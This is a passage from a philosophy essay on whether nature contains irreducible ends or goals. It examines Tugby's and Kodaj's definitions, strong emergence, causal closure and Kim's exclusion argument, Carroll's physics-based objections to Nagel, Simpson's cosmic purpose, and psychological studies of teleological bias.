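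This view could accommodate some impossible goals. Someone trying to accelerate a spaceship beyond the speed of light could be directed at a type of motion that the laws of physics prevent from ever having an instance. The theory is harder to extend to a mathematician trying to prove a false conjecture, because Tugby doubts that there are types for what is logically impossible. He suggests that her case may involve a separate kind of goal-directedness.

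### Kodaj's definition

Kodaj wants to define what he calls "spooky" teleology, the kind that modern science is supposed to have abolished. He uses the same three tests he applied to Hawthorne and Nolan's model: a definition must be intelligible to present-day metaphysicians, capture goal-directedness and conflict with standard physicalism. To pass the second test, it must also make having a goal an intrinsic feature of the thing that has it.

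The view that all powers are teleological passes the first test, because dispositions are a familiar topic, but fails the second because of the electron. Kodaj thinks it also fails the third, since a physicalist has nothing to deny in the interaction of charged particles. This conclusion is somewhat hasty, because a physicalist can accept that electrons repel one another and still deny that an unanalysable directedness explains why they do.

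On Kodaj's own definition, a thing has irreducible teleology towards a goal G if

On this view, a thing is directed at a goal G when it has a plastic and persistent disposition to reach G, and this disposition does not reduce to the properties of its parts or of other things.

The first clause excludes waterfalls, because a river diverted upstream will not curve back to the same cliff. Physicalists can accept this clause, which Kodaj counts as an advantage because both sides can agree that a rat in a maze has a goal and then argue about whether its disposition is reducible. The second clause excludes thermostats, whose behaviour follows from the bimetallic strip, the switch and the wiring. It would also exclude any creature whose directedness came wholly from a surrounding field, as in Babcock and McShea's theory.

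In the most extreme case, the disposition would not reduce even to the thing's other properties. A rat's disposition to reach food includes many narrower ones, such as dispositions to reach it from different entrances or past different barriers. If no other property of the rat underlay these, they would have in common only that they all end at the food. Kodaj concludes that the goal would then be part of the explanation of everything the rat did to reach it. The goal had the same role in Charles Taylor's basic law about rabbits, but here the goal-directedness belongs to the animal rather than to a law.

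### Why everything turns on strong emergence

A power of a whole is *strongly emergent* if the properties and arrangement of its parts do not fix whether the whole has it. Traffic jams are not strongly emergent, because they follow from what the drivers do. A soul without parts might satisfy Kodaj's definition without strong emergence, but a rat is made of cells. Suppose someone simulated every cell in a rat, using only complete and correct laws for how cells and their parts affect one another. If the simulated rat found its way through the maze, the rat's disposition would reduce to its parts, however flexible that disposition was. If the simulated rat got lost where real rats did not, we would have reason to think the whole rat had a power its cells did not give it.

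Tugby's position helps to show why the second clause of Kodaj's definition must mean that the parts do not fix the power, if it is to conflict with physicalism. Tugby thinks that the powers of a kidney or a thermostat rest on those of simpler things and are not strongly emergent. He still counts them as real, because they explain things that physics alone would not make intelligible. Nobody would learn what the thymus does for the immune system from a list of its electrons' movements. Tugby also denies that a power reduces to lower-level powers just because it rests on them, so a kidney's power might meet the second clause in his sense of irreducibility. But a physicalist could accept irreducibility in that sense, and the definition would then fail Kodaj's own third test.

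Tugby and Kodaj therefore take different things to be irreducible. For Tugby, even properties such as charge are irreducibly directed at ends, though they have no goals. Kodaj needs the whole thing to have a plastic and persistent disposition that its parts do not account for. Simpson (2023) argues in *Hylomorphism* that composite things must have *substantial forms* that transform their matter to have irreducible powers that affect events. A substantial form is, roughly, what Aristotle thought makes matter into a thing of a certain kind, such as a rat.

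Kodaj suggests organisms, ecosystems, human minds and societies as candidates for strong emergence, and says arguments for it are not hard to find. But plastic and persistent behaviour does not by itself show that a goal is irreducible, because a homing torpedo behaves that way too. Defenders of irreducible goals have to show, case by case, that the reductive explanations fail.

### Are these views naturalistic?

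None of these accounts needs a designer or anything else supernatural, and O'Connor describes the setting of Molnar's theory as "broadly naturalistic". Kroll draws on an argument from physics that scientists describe the most basic properties they know of, such as charge, mass and spin, by what particles with those properties are disposed to do. Kroll adds that if the laws of nature rest on such dispositions, then on his account at least some of those laws are already teleological, so ends would already be part of the world that physicists study.

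But physicists will make the same predictions whether or not they think charge is directed at an end, so no experiment on electrons could settle the question. Tugby nearly concedes this when he calls the nature of end-directedness a metaphysical issue that philosophy of science is unlikely to clarify much. Platonic types are also hard to fit into a single natural order, because they are abstract and would exist even if nothing in nature were an instance of them. A naturalist could accept the electron's dispositions without the types or the primitive directedness.

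Kodaj's kind of teleology conflicts more sharply with physicalism, but it may have a better claim to be naturalistic. If whole organisms had powers that their parts did not determine, and these powers affected how the organisms moved, biologists could in principle detect the effect. Naturalism does not require physics to determine everything, so someone could accept such powers as part of nature. A physicalist will reply that physical causes already account for every movement, leaving nothing for these powers to cause.

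## The objections from physicalism, and the replies

The physicalist's reply to irreducible powers applies equally to any other end that is not itself physical. It depends on a thesis called *causal closure*, which is the first premise below. For a rabbit running from a fox, the argument is:

1. *Closure.* Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, or physical causes that fix its chance.
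2. *Movement.* The rabbit's running is a physical event, and it has a cause.
3. *No double causing.* Such events do not regularly have two separate causes, each enough without the other.
4. So an end that is distinct from every physical fact does not cause the rabbit to run.

One physicalist objection adapts an argument about minds that *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* takes from David Papineau. Light from a fox, signals in a rabbit's nerves and the state of its muscles are together enough to make the rabbit run. If an irreducible end also made it run, the running would have two sufficient causes, like the death of a man whom two marksmen shoot through the heart at the same instant. That can happen, but it would be extraordinary if all purposeful animal movement were caused twice over in this way.

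The thesis includes a clause about chances because some physical events seem to have no sufficient cause. Suppose physical facts fix an atom's chance of decaying within the hour at 0.5. Nothing makes it decay at one moment rather than another, but an end that raised the chance to 0.6 would violate closure. *Varieties of Causal Closure* notes that the thesis would still not cover events that are purely random and have no cause. The version in *The Metaphysics of Emergence* (2005) covers them too, because it requires earlier physical events and laws to fix the probability of *every* physical event.

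Some philosophers hold the stronger thesis that physical effects have *only* physical causes. The argument would then not need the premise about double causing. But someone who believes in irreducible ends would have no reason to accept this thesis, since it denies that such ends have physical effects.

Physicists have not always accepted causal closure. According to *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain*, Leibniz's physics implied it, because he held that bodies change speed only when other bodies strike them. Newton allowed forces such as gravity to act without impact, and he did not limit how many kinds of force there could be. His followers added magnetic, chemical, vital and mental forces. The case for closure is therefore empirical. Scientists looked inside organisms for vital and mental forces and found only the forces that act everywhere else.

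### Kim's exclusion argument

The best-known form of the argument concerns a man climbing a ladder. In 1968 the philosopher Norman Malcolm argued that once we have explained the climb by what happened in the man's nerves and muscles, we can no longer explain it by his beliefs and desires. Alvin Goldman replied at once that both explanations could be correct. Jaegwon Kim reopened the dispute in *Mechanism, purpose, and explanatory exclusion* (1993) and defended the principle that no event has more than one complete and independent explanation. Kim reasoned that if an event in the man's brain was enough to send him up the ladder, he would have climbed whether or not he had the belief and desire, so they would be irrelevant to the climb.

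This is a problem even for people who do not believe in souls. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* explains, most philosophers now reject immaterial minds, but they still have to explain how a mental *property*, such as wanting something, can matter to what a body does.

The weak point in Kim's reasoning is its assumption that we could take away the man's desire and leave the event in his brain as it was. We could not do this if the desire depends on that event. Stephen Yablo gives the example of a pigeon that has been trained to peck at red things and pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's being scarlet was enough to make the pigeon peck, but its being scarlet and its being red are not separate causes in the way that two marksmen are. Nothing can be scarlet without being red, so it does not follow that the pigeon would have pecked whether or not the triangle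 was red.

This helps anyone who thinks that physical facts determine a creature's ends, but it does not help defend Kodaj's irreducible dispositions if the rat's parts do not determine whether the rat has them. We could then imagine removing the rat's end while every cell stayed the same, and if closure is true, the rat would still run to the food.

### Four replies

People who identify ends with physical facts can accept every premise. If the rabbit's end consists in a desire, and the desire is a state of its brain, then the end is one of the physical causes of its running, and the running is not caused twice. This is the safest reply, but it depends on a successful reduction of goals, which unreached goals and rival descriptions of the same goal make difficult.

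Another reply also accepts the conclusion, and denies only that an end must be a cause to explain. Sehon takes this view of human action, and Denis Walsh defends it for biology in *Mechanism and purpose* (2012). Walsh holds that a scientific explanation needs a relation that stays constant as circumstances vary, and a description of how one thing contributes to the other. In a mechanical explanation, the constant relation runs from mechanism to effect, as when a certain nerve signal always makes a certain muscle contract. In an explanation by ends, it holds between goal and means, as when the rabbit does what will get it away, wherever the fox and the burrow are. Walsh thinks that each explanation is complete, that neither can replace the other without loss, and that Kim's principle is therefore false.

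Walsh is right that we would lose something by keeping only the mechanical explanation. We could not learn from a list of nerve signals that the rabbit would have swerved if the fox had. But Kim's principle concerns explanations that are complete and *independent*, and it is doubtful that these two are independent, because the rabbit's nervous system explains why its movements suit its goal in so many situations. If they are not, Kim could accept both explanations and say that the mechanism underlies the teleological one. Walsh's reply supports what biologists say better than it supports the claim that ends make a difference to what happens.

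The third option is to treat ends as higher-level causes that belong to whole systems and work through their parts. Its defenders keep closure and question the premise about double causing, arguing that a whole and its parts do not compete. Ellis (2014), in *Enactivism and the New Teleology*, takes this route but complains that its supporters are often vague when they say that the higher level "constrains" the lower one. Every ordinary cause depends on background conditions. A switch, for example, turns on a lamp only if the bulb works and the circuit is complete. Calling such conditions a constraint explains nothing about purpose.

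Ellis proposes that a self-organising system differs from a lamp because it rearranges or replaces its own parts to provide the background conditions it needs. A brain recovering from a stroke reorganises itself, and a drug user's brain changes the size and number of its receptors to offset a chemical the drug oversupplies. Both changes are consistent with physical law. Ellis thinks this ability to reorganise is enough to distinguish an action, which starts from the organism's own needs, from a mere reaction to a stimulus.

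This claim is more definite than talk of constraint, and it gives the organism's purposes a causal role. But Ellis accepts that ordinary physical steps in the embryo produced the tendency to self-organise. Someone who knew all those steps and the laws they followed could predict the rearrangements without treating the purpose as an extra cause. The proposal makes ends compatible with a causally closed world by making them depend on physical facts, so it cannot support the view that ends are irreducible.

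The remaining option is to deny causal closure and accept that ends are real additions to physics. Thomas Nagel's law is incompatible with closure because it makes states on the path to life and mind more probable than physics implies. Saad's law about the effects of experiences is also incompatible with closure if those experiences are not physical.

### Carroll against Nagel

The physicist Sean Carroll answered Nagel in a 2013 blog post. Unlike most of Nagel's critics, Carroll accepts one of Nagel's main inferences, that if physics cannot explain consciousness, then physics is incomplete and completing it would require a drastic change. A few billion years ago there were no conscious creatures on Earth, only particles bumping into one another. If particles following the laws of physics would never have produced consciousness, they must have departed from those laws at some point. But Carroll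 argues that such a departure is so much at odds with what physicists have learned since Galileo that we have good reason to think physics can explain consciousness after all.

A reader objected that consciousness might accompany certain physical states without changing how any particle moves. Carroll replied that an addition to physics that doesn't change how particles behave has no effect on anything, including the sounds people make when they talk about their experiences. Nagel meant his law to have effects, so he has to accept that it changes what particles do. Carroll then asks how it changes them and, for example, whether energy and momentum are still conserved.

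Nagel might hope to avoid a conflict by changing only probabilities, since quantum physics does not determine exactly what will happen. But physics does say what the probabilities are. Carroll, in *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics* (2021), explains that quantum theory assigns each possible outcome *a* of a measurement a number called its amplitude, ψₐ. The *Born rule* then gives the probability of that outcome:

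p(a) = |ψₐ|²

There is no further structure behind this rule through which an end could affect the outcome. If an outcome has a probability of 0.5 under the rule and an end raises it to 0.6, the rule is false in that case. Carroll considers a modified rule in which the probability also depends on some mental feature of the situation. A teleological version could give extra weight to outcomes on the path to the end, as in the formula for Nagel's law. Carroll calls such a change a wild modification of physics, not a loophole in it.

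### How large would the effect be?

Suppose an experiment has two outcomes that are equally probable under the Born rule, and only one lies on the path to life. If the teleological law gives that outcome a weight of 1.5 and the other a weight of 1, its probability rises to 0.6. In 1,000 trials, standard physics predicts that it will occur about 500 times, with a standard deviation of about 16, while the teleological law predicts about 600. If standard physics is correct, a deviation that large, about six standard deviations, would occur by chance in fewer than one in a billion sets of 1,000 trials.

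A weaker bias is much harder to detect. If the true chance is 0.5 + δ, the expected excess after n trials is δn and the standard deviation is about ½√n, so the excess is 2δ√n standard deviations. For a chance of 0.501, it takes a million trials to reach two standard deviations. The expected number of occurrences would then be 500,000 under physics alone and 501,000 under the law, with a standard deviation of 500. Even then, chance alone produces a gap this large in either direction about once in twenty experiments, so a careful physicist would want several million more trials.

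Such a small bias would also do little to support Nagel's view. In the example of 40 chemical steps with even chances, raising each chance to 0.501 would make the whole sequence only about 8 per cent more likely. Raising each to 0.6 would make it nearly 1,500 times more likely, but it would still happen only about once in 750 million attempts. A small bias could matter more if its gains accumulated, because even 0.501 would produce a clear drift after enough steps. But Nagel wants ends to make life and mind *significantly* more probable than physics does, and in a sequence like this one that would require a large bias.

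These figures count strongly against a law that biases quantum events in general. They count less against Nagel's actual proposal, because the possible outcomes of a single-particle experiment are usually equally useless for producing life. The law would favour none of them, so the results would still fit the Born rule. To test the law directly, a chemist would have to repeat a reaction in which only some products lead towards life, and calculate from quantum theory what the proportions should be. For large molecules in water, an error of a tenth of one per cent in that calculation could easily hide a shift in probability from 0.5 to 0.501.

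Carroll admits that experiments with a few particles at a time do not strictly rule out new laws that apply only to complex systems. If Nagel's law is true, physics is false in cases where physicists have excellent reasons to expect it to hold, but it is an exaggeration to say that they have tested it in exactly those cases.

One of these reasons concerns energy. Carroll uses the name *Core Theory* for the combination of particle physics and weak gravity that covers everything in ordinary life. Experiments have confirmed it for collisions in which particles exchange up to 10¹¹ electron volts. Chemical reactions in organisms involve less than 100 electron volts, so the theory would have to fail at energies more than a billion times lower than those at which it has been tested successfully.

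The other reason is *locality*. In the Core Theory, what a field does at a point depends only on the fields at that point, so an electron obeys the same equation in a rock as in a brain. A law that applied only when the surrounding matter was complex enough would break this principle. A brain is also sparse by the standards of particle physics. It contains about 10²⁷ particles, but if we divide it into cubes as wide as the Compton wavelength of an electron, a natural unit of length for this purpose, there is fewer than one particle for every 100,000 cubes. Carroll sees no physical reason for the equations to fail in such sparse matter.

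Carroll allows that a part can respond to the whole when the part is itself complicated. Bacteria, for instance, have internal machinery that measures how many other bacteria are nearby, and they switch genes on or off accordingly. An electron has no such machinery, so it is hard to see how it could be sensitive to whether it is in a rat. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that the ends of a whole rat alter the movements of its electrons, though it does not prove that this is impossible. A reaction that repeatedly went differently inside living cells, after allowing for every known physical difference, would be evidence against the Core Theory. Nobody has produced such evidence, and Carroll's argument shows how strong it would need to be.

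### Can a purpose leave physics unchanged?

Simpson (2024), in *Cosmopsychism and the Laws of Physics*, replies to Carroll that the universe could have a purpose without any change to the known laws. He divides the physicalist's view into four claims: everything with causal powers belongs to the natural world; the laws hold independently of human minds; they operate blindly, with no goals; and nature is causally closed under them. Simpson gives up only the claim that the laws are blind, which he calls *mechanical dynamics*.

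Simpson uses Bohmian mechanics, a version of quantum theory in which particles always have definite positions and a wave function for the whole universe determines how each of them moves. He takes the wave function to represent a single power, belonging to the cosmos, to "choreograph" its particles. On his view, the cosmos is a substance with matter and form, as an animal is for Aristotle, and its form directs the particles towards life and complexity. The equation of motion describes how this power operates. Every particle moves as the equation requires, so no experiment on particles could count against the existence of this purpose.

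If the laws already determine every movement, it is fair to ask what a cosmic purpose explains. It cannot explain why a particle turned left when the laws alone would have sent it right, because that never happens. Simpson answers that the purpose explains the laws themselves, in particular why they are fine-tuned for life. On this view, the laws must have the form they do for the sake of the cosmic purpose, and they look accidental only when we leave that purpose out.

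This has an advantage over Goff's conscious universe, which seemed to come into existence too late to choose its own constants. Simpson's cosmos does not have to choose them, because its purpose belongs to its nature. But why is its nature directed at life and not at, say, producing as much hydrogen as possible? If there is no answer, the purpose is as brute as the constants were. The laws would also not be enough to produce life. In Bohmian mechanics, the particles' paths depend on their starting positions as well as the wave function, and some starting positions that the laws allow would presumably never lead to life. The cosmic power, as Simpson describes it, does not select the starting positions.

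Simpson also argues that physicalists have no good alternative, because each theory of laws brings in a mind. If laws govern events from outside, their fine-tuning suggests a divine lawmaker. If laws merely summarise events as simply and informatively as possible, human standards of simplicity help determine what the laws are. If laws express the powers of things, nature is already directed at ends. A physicalist can resist all three conclusions. Governing laws could have no further explanation, or there could be many universes, though Simpson rejects the many-universes explanation for the same reason as Goff. On the summary view, our standards may shape the summary without the events depending on us, just as a coastline doesn't depend on the scale we choose for a map. David Lewis, who defended this view, also hoped that one summary would be best by any reasonable standard. Powers may be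 directed only in the thin sense in which an electron is "directed" at repelling other electrons.

Simpson's claim to preserve closure also needs care. He adds that there may be no *purely* physical causes at the most basic level, because the cosmic power is both physical and mental. He can therefore accept the closure argument much as someone who identifies ends with physical facts does, by denying that the end is a separate cause. Unlike a reductionist, though, he explains the physics in terms of the end rather than the reverse. His view is consistent with everything Carroll knows about particles. Whether to accept it depends on how much we want an explanation of the laws, and on whether a purpose that makes no other difference is a good explanation.

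### Do we believe in ends only because of a bias?

A different objection is that people would believe in ends in nature whether or not there were any. In *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* (2013), Deborah Kelemen, Joshua Rottman and Rebecca Seston tested how deep the belief goes. They asked 80 physical scientists to judge 100 one-sentence explanations true or false. Some of the explanations gave purposes that scientists reject, such as "Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe". Half the scientists had as long as they liked, and the rest had just over three seconds for each sentence.

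Scientists who could take their time accepted 15 per cent of the unwarranted purpose explanations, and those in a hurry accepted 29 per cent, according to The Psychologist. The hurried scientists remained accurate on control sentences that had nothing to do with purposes, so haste did not simply make them careless. College students accepted more of the purpose explanations than the scientists did. In a second study, humanities academics also accepted more under time pressure, but no more than the scientists had. Long education of any kind seems to reduce the tendency, and training in science does not reduce it further.

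Rose's *Folk Intuitions of Actual Causation* reviews related work in which undergraduates accept that the sun radiates heat because warmth nurtures life, and young children accept that rocks are pointed to stop animals sitting on them. Adults who agree that nature is driven to preserve living things are more likely to accept purpose explanations, even of lifeless things. Rose concludes that people tend to treat nature as a whole as an agent. He also argues that we should reject judgements about what caused what when they come from this tendency or from a wish to blame someone. In 2017 Rose and the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer made a similar case about judgements of when several things make up a single object, which they think also depend on finding a purpose.

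Most early studies of the tendency to see purposes in nature tested people in Western countries. Rottman (2017) reasons that if the tendency belongs to human nature, it should also appear in China, where philosophical and religious traditions are very different. But even a tendency found in every society would not settle whether ends are real. People everywhere also tend to see faces in clouds, and this does not show that faces don't exist. A bias explains why someone might believe in ends without good evidence, which is a reason to give little weight to the mere feeling that nature has purposes, but it is not evidence that the belief is false.

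The experiments also depend on prior judgements about which purpose explanations are wrong, and those judgements seem correct. No theory of function based on natural selection implies that trees produce oxygen for the benefit of animals, and Aristotle would not have needed to say so either. But nobody in the study had to reject the claim that a rabbit runs in order to survive. Even if people habitually see purposes where there are none, some purposes may be real, and philosophers need a theory of ends partly to identify which ones are.

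Rose's objection is stronger against some views than others. If people see purposes in rocks because they imagine that nature has intentions, the bias undermines confidence in a cosmic mind. It matters less for Hawthorne and Nolan's law, which does not involve intentions and which they never claimed to find in nature. It matters more for Nagel, because he relies partly on his sense that the standard account of evolution is hard to believe. But his argument that consciousness needs an explanation of its own does not depend on that feeling, so a critic has to answer it separately. The bias also does not weaken the case from human action, because when someone boards a train to London, we know her purpose from what she says and does.

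### New physics, or the end of physicalism?

If physicists discovered a teleological law, they might add it to physics, as they once added gravity and magnetism. Whether this would refute physicalism depends on what "physical" means, and the philosopher Carl Hempel is usually credited with pointing out that both obvious definitions have problems. If the physical is whatever *present-day* physics describes, physicalism is probably already false, since physicists expect to revise their theories. If it is whatever a *finished* physics would describe, nobody yet knows what physicalism excludes, and finished physics might include ends.

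A common compromise is to count anything as physical if it is not mental at the most basic level. By this standard, Hawthorne and Nolan's law would be physics, because it mentions only a rock's position, its speed and the centre of the Earth, and we can write it as an equation. Kodaj is right that mainstream physicalists would deny that anything obeys the law, but they would deny it because rocks do not move that way. If rocks did, a physicist could measure the effect and publish the equation without changing their philosophy.

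Other proposed laws would be harder to reconcile with physicalism. Saad's law picks out the *appropriate* response to an experience, and Nagel's may have to refer to value or consciousness. If these notions could not be defined in terms of particles and fields, basic reality would include facts about reasons or minds, which the compromise rules out. Physicists might still measure the effects of such a law, which would make it part of science, and a naturalist could accept it. But its subject matter would still be mental, even if it were called physics.

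Kodaj's irreducible dispositions fall between these cases. A rat's power to reach food need not involve reasons, values or even consciousness, so a physicalist who excluded only basic mental facts could accept it. But if the rat's particles and the laws that govern particles everywhere left its behaviour partly open, a complete account of the particles would not fully explain what the rat does. Many physicalists would regard that as a defeat, because by physicalism they mean that the small-scale facts fix everything else. Others might keep the name and say that physics now had laws for whole animals. The name would matter less than the discovery that closure fails for the physics we have now and that the rat's end helps to determine where it runs.
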